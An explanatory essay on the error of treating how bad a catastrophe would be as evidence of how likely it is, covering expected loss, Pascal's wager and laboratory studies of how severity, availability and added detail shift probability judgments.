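# Mistaking how bad a catastrophe would be for how likely it is

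## What the error is and what it is not

Anyone who assesses a possible catastrophe has two questions to answer: how bad would it be, and how likely is it? The questions call for different evidence, but people often let their answer to one leak into their answer to the other, and psychologists have measured the leak in the laboratory. A short piece of reasoning shows how it happens:

1. An engineered virus could spread around the world before anyone had a vaccine.
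2. It could kill a billion people and bring down hospitals, food supplies and governments.
3. That would be devastating, worse than any war in history.
4. So it will probably happen within the next twenty years.

The mistake comes between lines 3 and 4, where "this would be devastating" becomes "this will probably happen". Line 1 establishes at most that the event is possible, and the next two lines describe the damage. Defending the conclusion would require other facts: how many people have the skill to build such a virus, how many of them would want to, how often attempts fail, and how fast health agencies contain an outbreak. The conclusion might still be true, but the lines above it give no reason to believe it.

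The severity-to-probability slide, or the slide for short, is the error of treating the badness of an outcome as if it were a reason to think the outcome likely. It resembles two fallacies found in logic textbooks. One is the appeal to consequences, in which a person decides whether a claim is true by asking whether its consequences are welcome. The other is the appeal to probability, in which a person concludes that something will happen because it can.

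### Probability, severity and expected loss

The probability of an event is how likely it is to happen within a stated period, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Its severity is how bad it would be if it happened, measured in deaths, money or another stated unit. Expected loss is calculated by multiplying the probability of each possible outcome by its severity and adding up the results.

expected loss = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + …

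The sum is needed because most hazards come in several sizes, each with its own probability. In a survey by MIT FutureTech, a research group, experts considered 24 risks from AI. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. An expert could give the catastrophic level only two points without implying that it would be any less harmful.

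Suppose there are two hazards, each with only one possible death toll. One has a 10% chance of killing 1,000 people, so its expected loss is 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 deaths. The other has a 0.1% chance of killing a million people, so its expected loss is 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 deaths. The million-death hazard is a hundredth as likely but has ten times the expected loss. If the same money would remove either hazard, it should go to the million-death one. Whoever spends it should still be 99.9% confident that the disaster would not have happened even without the spending.

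The word "risk" makes these two quantities easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common meanings of the word, including both quantities. One is the probability of the unwanted event, as when a doctor puts a smoker's risk of an early death at about 50%. Another is that probability multiplied by the event's severity. This second meaning entered risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an assessment of nuclear power plants, and is now the standard technical sense in many disciplines. An analyst who calls the million-death hazard "the greater risk" is right in the technical sense, but a reader who takes "risk" to mean probability will wrongly conclude that this hazard is more likely, even without being swayed by fear or drama.

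Mistaking severity for likelihood also distorts estimates of expected loss. Suppose an assessor, shaken by the thought of a million deaths, puts the probability at 5% when the evidence supports 0.1%. The expected loss rises from 1,000 deaths to 50,000. She has counted the severity twice, once when she inflated the probability and again when she multiplied it by the number of deaths.

### Four claims that sound alike

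Much of the confusion arises because people use a few statements about disasters almost interchangeably. The million-death hazard shows how much these statements differ in meaning.

| Claim | What would support it | Is it true of the million-death hazard? |
|---|---|---|
| The event is likely. | Evidence that its probability is high | No: the probability is 0.1% |
| The event is worth preventing even if it is unlikely. | A cut in expected loss that justifies the cost | Yes, at any reasonable price for 1,000 expected deaths |
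| The event is worth thinking about. | Stakes high enough that a better estimate could change what people do | Yes |
| Nobody can rule the event out. | The lack of any proof that its probability is zero | Yes, as it is of almost everything |

Only "the event is likely" means that the probability is high. "Nobody can rule it out" means just that the probability is above zero, so it could be one in three or one in a trillion. People tend to switch between the claims in an argument. A speaker asserts that a disaster is coming, a listener doubts it, and the speaker replies that nobody can rule it out. The reply is correct but doesn't support the assertion. Asking the speaker for a number usually makes clear which claim they are making.

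An event can be worth studying even if it is unlikely. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites an estimate of about one in a billion per year for a large asteroid impact, and notes that governments still spend large sums on assessing the danger. The high stakes justify the spending. The paper also argues that an additional one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths deserves further consideration, while the same additional chance of a house fire does not. The probabilities are equal, but the expected loss from ignoring the risk is a thousand deaths in the first case and a millionth of a house in the second.

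The same paper explains why careful people can so rarely rule a catastrophe out. Suppose a scientific report puts the probability of some disaster at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the argument in the report is sound, and arguments sometimes contain mistakes. Write X for "the catastrophe occurs" and A for "the argument is sound". Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

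where P(X | A) is the probability of the catastrophe given a sound argument. Ord and colleagues suppose a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The second product is then one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. They think a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is, if anything, generous to the report, since one statistical model put the share of papers that journals would retract, if all of them faced the scrutiny of the top tier, at between one in a thousand and one in a hundred.

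This correction raises the probability of a frightening event a thousandfold, but it doesn't mistake severity for likelihood, because severity appears nowhere in the formula. A report that gave one-in-a-billion odds for a trivial mishap would need the same correction, and the stakes only determine whether it is worth making. The correction can also lower an estimate. If a report declared a disaster almost certain, the chance of a flaw in its argument would reduce the probability. The corrected figure in the example is still one in a million, so a person who concludes that the disaster is likely because the experts may have made a mistake is greatly overestimating the risk.

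### Probability neglect, precaution and Pascal's wager

The error is a mistaken belief about how likely a catastrophe is. Three other things look like it because they also lead people to take great trouble over an unlikely disaster.

Probability neglect is the most similar error. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein 2002), a law-review essay, uses the term for people's tendency, under strong emotion, to attend to how bad an outcome is and hardly at all to how likely it is. For example, after an airliner crashes for unknown reasons, perhaps because of terrorists, many people take the train for the next few weeks, including some who acknowledge that the statistical risk of flying is exceedingly small. Those travellers judge the probability correctly but don't use it in their decision, though Sunstein notes that some avoid flying partly to spare themselves anxiety, which may be reasonable. Someone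 who mistook severity for likelihood would instead believe that the next plane was likely to crash. Better accident statistics might change that person's mind, but they would make little difference to a traveller who already accepts them. Probability neglect can also lead people to treat a danger as nonexistent when its probability over a lifetime is far from trivial.

Precaution need not involve any mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes pessimism, which is giving bad outcomes a higher probability than the most plausible one, from cautiousness, which is a way of choosing. A cautious person avoids options that might end very badly, even when this lowers expected value, and can do so with perfectly accurate probabilities. Mistaking severity for likelihood produces pessimism. The usual example of caution is an aircraft engine that may or may not have a serious defect.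 Grounding the plane is the right decision on a modest suspicion, because a needless delay is so much less harmful than a crash, and the engineer who grounds it is not claiming that the engine is probably faulty. The precautionary principle in international law is similar. Under the definition in the 1992 Rio Declaration and in European treaties, governments may, and often should, act against a danger that scientists reasonably suspect but have not yet proved.

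People disagree about how much caution is reasonable. A 1-in-1,000 chance that one person dies has an expected loss of 0.001 deaths, while a 1-in-100,000 chance that fifty people die has an expected loss of 0.0005. Anyone who goes strictly by expected loss must therefore prefer the second risk. Many people would prefer the first, and some philosophers object that the expected-value rule forbids this extra aversion to large disasters. Both sides accept the same two probabilities but disagree about how to value a large loss. A person can give large disasters extra weight without overestimating how likely they are.

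Then there is Pascal's wager, which comes up in nearly every argument about small chances of enormous outcomes. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that a person should bet on the existence of God because the possible reward is infinite. Let p be the probability that God exists and f the finite payoff of having believed if God does not. The expected value of belief is then

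(∞ × p) + f × (1 − p) = ∞

for any p above zero, however small, whereas the expected value of unbelief is finite. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* puts it, Pascal offers prudential reasons for believing in God and no evidential ones. He even insists that we do not know whether God exists. The size of the reward never raises p. In one respect the wager does come close to the slide, since on some readings Pascal wants the gambler to end up actually believing, and to do so because of the stakes. But he recommends this openly, as a profitable thing to do. A person who makes the slide thinks that the stakes are evidence.

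The standard objections to Pascal's wager are that infinite value may not make sense and that rival gods might punish the same belief. These objections have little force against ordinary preparation for unlikely harm. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that preparing for the risk of human extinction from AI is preparation of this ordinary kind. People who work on AI safety put that risk at figures such as 10% or 50%, and the post puts it at perhaps 1%. People often reason about 1% chances (1% is roughly the share of people with red hair). A commenter replied that critics who invoke Pascal usually have a different small number in mind, the probability that the future will hold the septillions of people whom some advocates count when they estimate the stakes. That seems a fair correction, but it concerns how bad extinction would be, and the 1%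 or 10% chance of extinction still has to be judged on its own evidence.

### The opposite error

Severity can also push an estimate down. A person finds some catastrophe too terrible to accept and concludes that it will not happen, because somebody would step in or things never get that bad. This is wishful thinking, and it has the same fault as the slide, because how unbearable an event would be is not evidence of how likely it is. It can damage a decision just as much. If the assessor of the million-death hazard had recoiled from it and written 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the expected loss would have been 10 deaths, and the hazard would have ranked below the one that threatens a thousand people.

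A more sophisticated version of the error is to infer that an outcome is improbable because the stakes are high. *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (Yudkowsky, 2009) describes how people use this inference to dismiss cryonics, the practice of preserving the dead at very low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. They reason that the payoff would be large enough to justify cryonics even if the probability of success were tiny, conclude that the probability is tiny, and so see no reason to think about it further. The conclusion that the probability is tiny doesn't follow. They haven't examined the probability, and only assume it is tiny because the large payoff reminds them of Pascal's wager. Yudkowsky thinks that cryonics has a substantial chance of working, but the dismissal is invalid even if he is wrong about that. People make the same mistake about catastrophes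 when they say "you only worry about this because the stakes are so high, so it must be far-fetched".

Severity is sometimes evidence about probability. Large asteroids hit the Earth less often than small ones. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by two critics of such forecasts, describes how scientists extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen. Here a worse event is less likely for a physical reason that anyone can check, so an assessor who lowers an estimate on such grounds is using evidence, however horrifying the event is.

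This error is hardest to control for existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or any other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term prospects. There are no past cases to count. A forecaster who says 5% by 2100 will wait most of a lifetime for a result, and if extinction occurs, nobody will be left to check the forecast. Dread can therefore inflate an estimate, or disbelief can lower it, for decades without any event to correct it. This is one reason people were still arguing in 2026 over p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI will bring about extinction or something comparable. The stakes are also higher than for any other kind of catastrophe, which magnifies the effect of any error in the estimate. With eight billion people alive, a 0.01% chance of extinction means 800,000 expected deaths, while a 1% chance means 80 million.

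## What experiments show about severity and judged probability

To find out whether severity alters a probability estimate, an experimenter has to change how bad an outcome is while keeping its true probability the same. Data from ordinary life seldom allow this, because terrible events tend to be rarer than mild ones. In one early study, radiographers overestimated the probability that a growth was a malignant tumour rather than a harmless cyst. Dread of cancer might explain this, but so might the rarity of malignant tumours, since people overestimate how often rare things happen whether or not they are dreadful. Weather forecasters who gave severe storms too high a probability may also have been overestimating a rare event. In his Cardiff University doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability*, Harris (2009) reviewed decades of such findings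 and concluded that none directly showed severity changing anyone's estimate.

### An orchard and a bomber

*Estimating the probability of negative events* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) reports five experiments in which everyone could see the true probability, and the thesis adds two more.

In the basic version, online volunteers saw grids of 2,236 coloured cells, each representing an apple tree. Grey trees bore good apples and yellow trees bore bad ones. Each person judged three grids, in which yellow cells made up less than 5%, half, and more than 90% of the total. Counting the cells would have taken too long, so people had to estimate. One group read that the bad apples were fatally poisonous and that the farmer's young daughter often picked fruit in the orchard. The other group read that the bad apples were merely sour. Everyone then estimated the chance, from 0 to 100% in steps of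 five points, that the daughter would get a bad apple if she picked one at random. Both groups saw the same grids, so any systematic difference between their estimates had to come from the story.

The people who read about poison gave higher estimates. The table lists all seven experiments, with the number of people left after Harris excluded those who, for example, ranked the three grids in the wrong order.

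| Scenario | What differed between groups | People analysed | Difference in average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | Poisonous or sour apples | 73 | About 5 points higher for poison |
| Orchard, exact repeat | Poisonous or sour apples | 100 | About 3 points higher for poison |
| Orchard, new colours and proportions | Poisonous or sour apples | 227 | About 3 points higher for poison |
| Bomber | Bomb may hit a city or empty fields | 61 | None detected |
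| Bomber, map with a grid | Bomb may hit a city or empty fields | 110 | None detected |
| Orchard, poisonous apples only | Farmer can or cannot still protect his daughter | 192 | About 3 points higher when he can |
| Debris from training flights | Town or wasteland below; air force can or cannot choose another site | 205 | Higher for the town, but only when the air force can choose |

The thesis gives most of its averages only as charts, so the gaps in the table were calculated from its test statistics. They are averages over the three grids. These gaps are small compared with the errors people made even when the outcome was mild. In the first two experiments, people who read about sour apples rather than poisonous ones estimated a share at 13% on average when it was actually less than 5%, an overestimate of at least eight points.

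The bomber story produced no severity effect. In it, a plane low on fuel has to drop its bomb inside a circle on a map, and the bomb explodes unless it lands in the river. One group read that the ground was a densely populated city whose inhabitants would all die, and the other that it was uninhabited fields. The two groups gave much the same probability estimates. Harris suspected that the map was harder to see as a set of countable cases than the orchard had been, so he repeated the experiment with a grid over the map and got the same result. Neither bomber experiment was among the five in the journal article, so someone who read only the article would think the effect more reliable than it was.

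One possible explanation for the difference is that the bomb will fall whatever anyone thinks, whereas the farmer could still keep his daughter out of the orchard. To test this, Harris told everyone that the apples were poisonous and varied what the farmer could do. In one version, he had already tried everything feasible. In the other, he was deciding whether to put up an electric fence, which carried a small risk of hurting the girl, and had asked the participant for an estimate to help him decide. People gave higher estimates when the fence was still an option, except for the grid where nearly every tree was poisonous. Fear alone doesn't explain this result, because the poisoned apple was just as frightening in both versions. But people in the fence version were also advising a worried father who had asked for their help, and that request may have raised their estimates as much as his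 ability to act did.

The debris experiment added a decision to the bomber scenario, which was meant to make its results consistent with the other findings. The air force was choosing a site for training flights, and participants estimated the chance that falling debris would hit the land beside a river. Estimates were higher for a town than for wasteland when the air force could use another site, but about the same when it could not. However, the overall test of whether this control changed the effect of severity was not statistically significant. A more specific test favoured the predicted pattern, in which only the combination of severity and control raises estimates. But severity and control had also each raised estimates separately, and two separate effects would produce a partly similar pattern. The experiments therefore make it plausible that control matters, but do not establish that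 it does.

### Why a careful person might guess high

Harris explains his results by asymmetric loss, in which underestimating a probability does more harm than overestimating it, or the reverse. His example is a person whose colleague is in hospital with meningitis. If she underestimates her own chance of catching it, she may ignore the first symptoms and get treatment too late. If she overestimates it, she worries and spends time on a check-up. With a cold, neither mistake matters much. Weber (1994), in *From subjective probabilities to decision weights*, had already used unequal losses to explain why judgments of likelihood often depend on what is at stake. Harris added that the losses arise only if somebody will act on the estimate.

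The reasoning starts with a person who has only a range in mind for the true rate, and whose estimate somebody will use to make a decision. An estimate that is too low may lead to a more harmful mistake than one that is too high. Since she can't rule out error, she gives a figure towards the top of her range.

Suppose she thinks the true rate lies between 0 and 10%, with every value equally likely. Each percentage point by which her report falls short of the truth costs nine units, and each point by which it overshoots costs one. If she reports r%, then

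expected cost = r²/20 + 9 × (10 − r)²/20

where the first term covers the cases in which she guessed too high and the second the cases in which she guessed too low. A report of 5%, the middle of the range, has an expected cost of 12.5 units. A report of 9% has an expected cost of 4.5, and no other report does better. To see why, imagine her raising the report a little at a time. Each small increase costs something if the truth lies below her figure, and saves nine times as much if the truth lies above it. So she should keep going until the truth is nine times as likely to lie below her figure as above it. That point is the 90th percentile of her range, which is 9%.

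The same calculation can also lower a report. If false alarms are nine times as bad as misses, the best report is the 10th percentile, which is 1%. The less unsure she is, the smaller the adjustment. Had she known that the rate was between 4% and 6%, the relative harms in the original example would have moved her only from 5% to 5.8%. If nobody will use her number, neither mistake does any harm and she has no reason to adjust it up or down, which is how Harris explains the bomber case.

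Given what she believes, the probability of the event is still 5%, the average of the rates she considers possible, not 9%. A planner who multiplies her 9% by the number of deaths counts severity twice. The unequal consequences should affect the choice of what to do, not the probability.

### Does the belief change, or only the report?

A forecaster who privately thinks a catastrophe is 5% likely but says 9% has not mistaken severity for probability, since she doesn't treat the badness of the outcome as evidence. One who has come to believe 9% is much closer to making that mistake. The difference matters in practice because only the first has a different number to give if someone asks for her real opinion.

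Harris divides estimation into gathering evidence, forming an internal estimate and reporting it. He rules out the first stage as the source of the bias, because the grid stayed in view and closer attention to it should have made people more accurate. Instead, the poison story moved estimates further above the truth on the grids with few or a moderate number of bad trees. He leans towards the internal estimate as the source, though he says it is hard to decide between that and the reporting stage. Some of his evidence comes from a 1999 bargaining experiment by Bottom and Paese, in which buyers and sellers of a used truck privately wrote down their guesses of the other side's limit. The guesses leaned in their own favour, even though their opponents would never see them. When the two sides revealed their limits at the end, some participants still believed their own guesses and decided that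 their opponents were lying.

That looks like belief, but guessing a stranger's price is quite different from judging the chance of a disaster. In a 1966 experiment by Slovic, some participants clearly adjusted only what they reported, not what they believed. They estimated which of several bags of coloured chips they were drawing from, and certain bags would cost them money. When Slovic paid them for accuracy, some deliberately overstated the probability of a costly bag so that, if they did have that bag, the payment for a good forecast would offset part of the loss.

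A direct test would be to ask the same person for both her own best guess and the figure she would give the farmer. If only the figure for the farmer rose when the apples became poisonous, severity would be affecting what she reports rather than what she believes. Another test would be to let her choose between a bet that pays a prize if a randomly chosen tree has bad apples and a bet that pays the same prize on a wheel with known odds. The odds at which she has no preference would show how likely she thinks bad apples are, and no child's safety would depend on her answer.

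Later work complicates the idea that severity affects people's probability estimates only when those estimates can influence a decision. In *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) gave students in London a £5 note and told them about a game in which the player would draw a counter from a bag of six, four times, replacing it each time. The player would lose the £5 if the one red counter came up at least once. Other students heard about the same game with no money at stake, and some students in each group were told that another person would be the player. Across 200 students, the average estimate of the chance of drawing red was 45.7% with money at stake and 37.2% without. Nobody could affect the draw, so on the asymmetric-loss account there should have been little or no difference.

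The true probability in that game is about 52%. Both groups guessed too low, and the prospect of a loss brought people closer to the right answer. A severity effect is a difference between two groups' estimates, and the higher estimates aren't necessarily less accurate.

The researchers repeated the game with a procedure designed to convince players that the £5 was really theirs, and found no overall effect of severity among the 189 people they analysed. When they combined the two runs, they found no significant difference between them, and they suggest that chance explains the mismatch. If so, the eight-point gap in the first run is probably an overestimate.

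Another explanation would cover cases in which people have no control. Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, proposed that high stakes create arousal, which people mistake for a sign that the event is likely. This would raise estimates for very good outcomes as well as very bad ones. However, de Molière and Harris (2016), in *Conceptual and direct replications fail to support the stake-likelihood hypothesis*, could not reproduce the earlier results, and their pooled analysis favoured no effect. Experiments with good outcomes have generally failed to find an effect. Harris ran four more in his thesis and found that desirability made no difference.

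### Reading severity into words

Many warnings to the public describe probability in words. A doctor says that a side effect is "possible", or a report calls a flood "unlikely", and people have to estimate the probability themselves. In 1990, Weber and Hilton asked people to assign numbers to such words in medical scenarios. In some scenarios, people gave the same word a higher probability when the illness was worse.

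The results were mixed, however. Only four of their scenarios, taken from an older study, showed a reliable increase with severity. Harris points out that in the most serious of the four, the patient was still considering a flu vaccination that could have life-threatening side effects, while in the milder ones, such as a wart that might grow back, the patient had little to decide. He takes this as support for asymmetric loss, but the support is thin because the contrast depends so heavily on one scenario. Fischer and Jungermann found the reverse in 1996, with lower numbers for more severe events.

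Giving a lower number for a more severe event can be sensible. People know that severe events are usually rarer, and they interpret vague words by context. In experiments with marbles, people asked to take "several" took more from a fuller tray. Similarly, "likely" may suggest a lower probability for death from surgery than for a sore throat. A reader who adjusts for this is using a base rate, meaning how often events of that kind have happened. An experimenter who compares a mild illness with a grave one therefore changes the base rate as well as the severity.

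Politeness can lead listeners to judge a severe outcome more likely. Bonnefon and Villejoubert argued in 2006 that speakers often use words like "possibly" to soften bad news. A friend who tells you that your breath is "possibly" the reason people avoid you may be quite sure of it. Patients know that doctors do this, so the graver the diagnosis, the more readily they take "possibly" as tact and the higher the probability they infer. On this explanation, listeners are correcting for understatement, often rightly, and severity has not distorted their beliefs.

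Among studies of probability words, the cleanest evidence of a severity effect comes from Harris and Corner, who tried to deal with the problem of base rates in 2011. They used the kind of wording found in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which attaches a range to each of its phrases, so that "unlikely" means a probability of no more than 33%. They kept the event the same, an "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" rise in sea level, and changed only its consequences. People took the phrase to mean a higher probability when the rise would make an island disappear than when high cliffs protected the island. Since the rise was equally rare in both stories, its base rate can't explain the difference. Tact is also a weaker explanation here than when a doctor talks to a patient, because a scientific panel has no patient's feelings to spare.

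Stated probabilities can rise as people pass them on, even when the outcome isn't severe. In *Subjective Probability Increases Across Communication Chains*, Harris, Kau and Liefgreen (2024) passed probabilities along chains of five to seven groups. People at each stage turned a word into a number or a number into a word, and their answers were given to the next group. Over four studies, the probabilities rose along the chains for severe, mild and pleasant outcomes. The researchers think the most likely reason is that each message directs attention to the event happening. So if the stated probability of a catastrophe rises from a technical report to a summary to a headline, the catastrophe's severity is only one possible cause.

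### When bad outcomes seem less likely

Psychologists have long reported a bias in the opposite direction, which they call unrealistic optimism. In the standard method, which Weinstein introduced in 1980, people compare their own chance of some misfortune with the average person's, often on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). If nobody is biased, the answers should average zero. They usually average less than zero, and researchers have concluded that people think they are safer than they really are.

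Harris and colleagues argued in 2017 that the method finds optimism even where there is none. Take lung cancer, which about 6% of people in the UK get, and imagine that everyone knows their own future perfectly. The 6% who will get it answer +3. The other 94% will not, and they might modestly answer −1. The average is

(0.06 × 3) + (0.94 × −1) = −0.76

which looks like optimism, although every person answered correctly. The scale stops at +3, so the unlucky few can't give an answer high enough to balance the many. Small samples make matters worse, because they are more likely to contain too few of the unlucky minority than too many.

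If this criticism is right and the negative averages come from rarity, not hope, people should also rate themselves less likely than average to enjoy rare good fortune. The researchers asked 102 students to compare their own chances of experiencing 40 events with the average, on a scale from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.32 for bad events and −0.46 for good ones, such as marrying a millionaire or winning national recognition in their profession. Optimists should have scored above zero on the good events. The students' estimates of how common the events were explained 58% of the variation in ratings between events, while their desire for the events explained none on its own. In another experiment, people saw a grid of hospital beds, some of them contaminated with a deadly infection, and estimated either their own chance of getting a contaminated bed or that of a student named Sarah.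 Those estimating their own chance were no more hopeful than those estimating Sarah's.

The criticism undermines much of the evidence that people are optimistic about their own safety, but it doesn't prove that they aren't. In any case, unrealistic optimism concerns how people expect to fare compared with others, and in human extinction everyone would fare the same.

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence that fear can lower an estimate. In five experiments, 1,714 people had to identify patterns, some of which meant they might get an electric shock or lose money. They were worse at recognising the patterns that carried a threat, as if they preferred not to see them. The bias was larger when the patterns were ambiguous. Paying people more for accuracy reduced it only when extra effort could make the pattern clearer.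 The bias disappeared when the patterns signalled a possible gain of money, which suggests anxiety caused it.

The participants could do nothing to prevent the shock. People may guess high when a warning might help and low when it would only distress them. This rule fits the shock and orchard results and would explain why the same catastrophe could produce both alarm and denial, but it doesn't fit the first £5 game, where a hopeless situation raised estimates. It also doesn't fit the research on bracing, the habit of expecting the worst so that bad news will hurt less.

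Shepperd, Findley-Klein and colleagues (2000), in *Bracing for Loss*, told 78 students that a billing error had affected a quarter of the student body. Some read that affected students would have to pay an extra $78 in three weeks, and others that affected students would get $78 back. Students who were short of money gave a higher probability of being billed than students who were comfortable, but need made no difference to estimates of getting a refund. In later experiments, needy students were pessimistic about their own bill but not about a friend's bill or other kinds of event. A high estimate could benefit them only by protecting them from disappointment.

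Bracing depends on how soon people expect to learn the outcome. Taylor and Shepperd found in 1998 that people awaiting medical test results became less optimistic when the condition was severe, but only if they expected the results soon. University students who were about to look for work likewise lowered their estimates of their first salary just before graduation, while other students did not. Someone making a forecast about the year 2100 won't soon learn whether it was right, so bracing probably has little influence on the forecast. It might matter more for a warning about next month.

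### From laboratory losses to extinction

The worst outcomes in these experiments were imaginary deaths, and the worst real ones were electric shocks and small losses of money. The little evidence available doesn't support the assumption that if a poisoned apple adds three points to an estimate, the end of humanity must add far more. In an online experiment with 389 Americans, Harris and colleagues used one story in which bad luck with dice cost $100 and another in which a falling container poisoned a city's water and killed thousands. People rated the poisoning as much worse. Severity raised estimates overall, but the researchers detected no difference in the size of the effect between the two stories. One comparison can't show that the effect stops growing with the stakes, and two imaginary scenarios may not feel as different as the real events would.

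The results are also hard to apply to catastrophes because the orchard grids covered probabilities from just under 5% to over 90%, and many estimates of catastrophe are far lower. If severity adds three percentage points to any estimate, it turns a true 0.1% into 3.1%, which is 31 times too high. If it multiplies estimates by about 1.2, as a move from 13% to 16% would, it turns 0.1% into 0.12%, which hardly matters. A scale with five-point steps can't distinguish these possibilities for tiny probabilities, so someone who wants to correct an extinction forecast for the severity effect doesn't know how much to adjust it.

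People judging the orchard also had a picture that contained the right answer, which no forecaster of extinction has. On the asymmetric-loss account, the wider a person's range of plausible values, the further her report can shift when one kind of error is worse than the other. That leaves more room for distortion in a forecast about an unprecedented event than in a guess about coloured cells. The direction of the distortion depends on which error the forecaster thinks is worse. A scientist advising a government that could still prevent a disaster is in much the same position as the farmer's adviser, and has a reason to guess high. An official who expects ridicule or a large bill after a false alarm has a reason to guess low. In the orchard, guessing high was always the safer mistake, and the experiments did not measure what happens when a forecaster has both reasons at once.

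## How vivid stakes direct attention and imagination

People judging the orchard could look at the trees, but someone judging the chance of an engineered pandemic has to rely on memory and imagination, and severity affects both. A terrible outcome draws attention, so people read about it, talk about it and picture it happening. It then comes to mind easily, and they take that ease as a sign that such things happen often. A person who reaches an estimate this way believes it, whereas a person responding to asymmetric loss guesses high to be safe.

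### Ease of recall

The step from ease of recall to judged frequency has the oldest evidence. In *Availability*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they named the availability heuristic. It usually works because common things are easier to recall than rare ones, but it fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

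In one experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first letter of an English word or as the third. All five are more common in third place. But people can think of words much more easily by their first letter, and 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. In another experiment, people listened to 39 names, of which 19 belonged to famous people of one sex and 20 to less famous people of the other. Afterwards, 80 of 99 listeners thought the sex with the famous names had more names on the list. A separate group tried to write the names down, and on average remembered about 12 of the famous ones and 8 of the others.

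Fame made names easier to recall without making them more numerous, and horror may likewise make disasters easier to recall without making them more common. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people overestimate the chances of plane crashes and of winning the sweepstakes because they dwell on them. None of the ten studies in their paper involved a frightening outcome, so this was a conjecture.

When an event has never happened, people have no examples to recall, so they try to imagine how it could happen and judge how likely it is by how easily a convincing story comes to mind. If none does, they may treat the event as impossible. Tversky and Kahneman cite the geographer Robert Kates, who found in 1962 that people managing land on flood plains seemed to treat recent floods as the upper limit of the losses worth worrying about.

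### Judging causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues looked for these errors in judgments about real dangers. They told one group of students that motor-vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, and asked them to estimate the yearly deaths from 40 other causes. The table shows some results from the 39 students whose answers they analysed. The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few enormous guesses.

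| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate | Estimate divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 190 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 7.6 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 1.2 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 4.2 |
| Fire | 7,380 | 3,814 | 0.52 |
| Drowning | 7,380 | 1,989 | 0.27 |
| Accidental falls | 17,425 | 2,585 | 0.15 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 0.45 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.05 |
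| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 0.05 |

Drama explains only part of the most striking contrast, between botulism and stroke. These students guessed too high for every cause that killed fewer than about 800 people a year, and too low for every cause that killed more. They even guessed 88 deaths a year from smallpox, which had killed nobody in the United States since 1949. Pulling all the guesses towards the middle in this way would inflate the estimate for botulism even if it were no more dramatic than diabetes.

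Causes with similar death tolls make a fairer comparison. Lightning killed slightly more people than tornadoes, yet the students thought tornadoes killed over five times as many. They estimated that homicide killed more than three times as many people as accidental falls, although the true figures were close, and that fire killed nearly twice as many as drowning.

To explain such differences, Lichtenstein and colleagues examined the errors that remained after adjusting for people's general tendency to overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. Of the eight characteristics they measured, the number of deaths reported in the local newspaper predicted these errors best, with a correlation of nearly 0.6. In 184 days, the newspaper reported 278 deaths by homicide and 29 by suicide, although suicide killed more people nationally. It reported none from diabetes or breast cancer.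 People also gave high estimates for causes that kill several people at once. After adjusting for how common each cause was, the researchers found that six of the seven that scored highest for deaths per incident were among the ten most overestimated.

The study did not vary severity while holding everything else constant, so it can't show how much of the error came from horror and how much from publicity. Young people may also underestimate stroke because they know few people who have died of one. But the comparisons show that one danger can seem much larger than another with the same death toll.

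Warning people about the bias didn't help in a follow-up experiment. Students saw 19 comparisons that earlier students had judged badly, along with the earlier answers, and tried to give better ones. Some first read an explanation of how publicity and memorable cases distort such judgments. On average, about 54% of those who read it came closer to the truth than the earlier answer, compared with 52% of those who didn't.

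### Why added detail persuades

Picturing a catastrophe means filling in who does what, where and how. Each detail makes the story easier to see, but the whole story can only become less probable, because more things have to happen. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a combination of events more likely than one of those events alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found it in forecasts of disaster. In April 1982, they asked students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year. The average answer was 2.2%. Other students judged how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people, and their average was 3.1%. The California flood is one way the North American flood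 could happen, so it can't be more likely.

Professional experience did not prevent this error. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul, Tversky and Kahneman put similar questions to 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group put the probability of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the probability of both such a suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland at 0.47%, more than three times as high.

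The invasion makes the break in relations seem more likely because it supplies a reason for it. Tversky and Kahneman think that people naturally ask how likely the break would be if Russia invaded, and that the high answer raises their estimate of the chance that both events happen. Another experiment supports the idea that the link matters. Students read about a Mr F., chosen at random from a health survey, and 58% mistakenly thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the question paired Mr F.'s heart attack with the age of an unrelated Mr G., only 29% made the same mistake.

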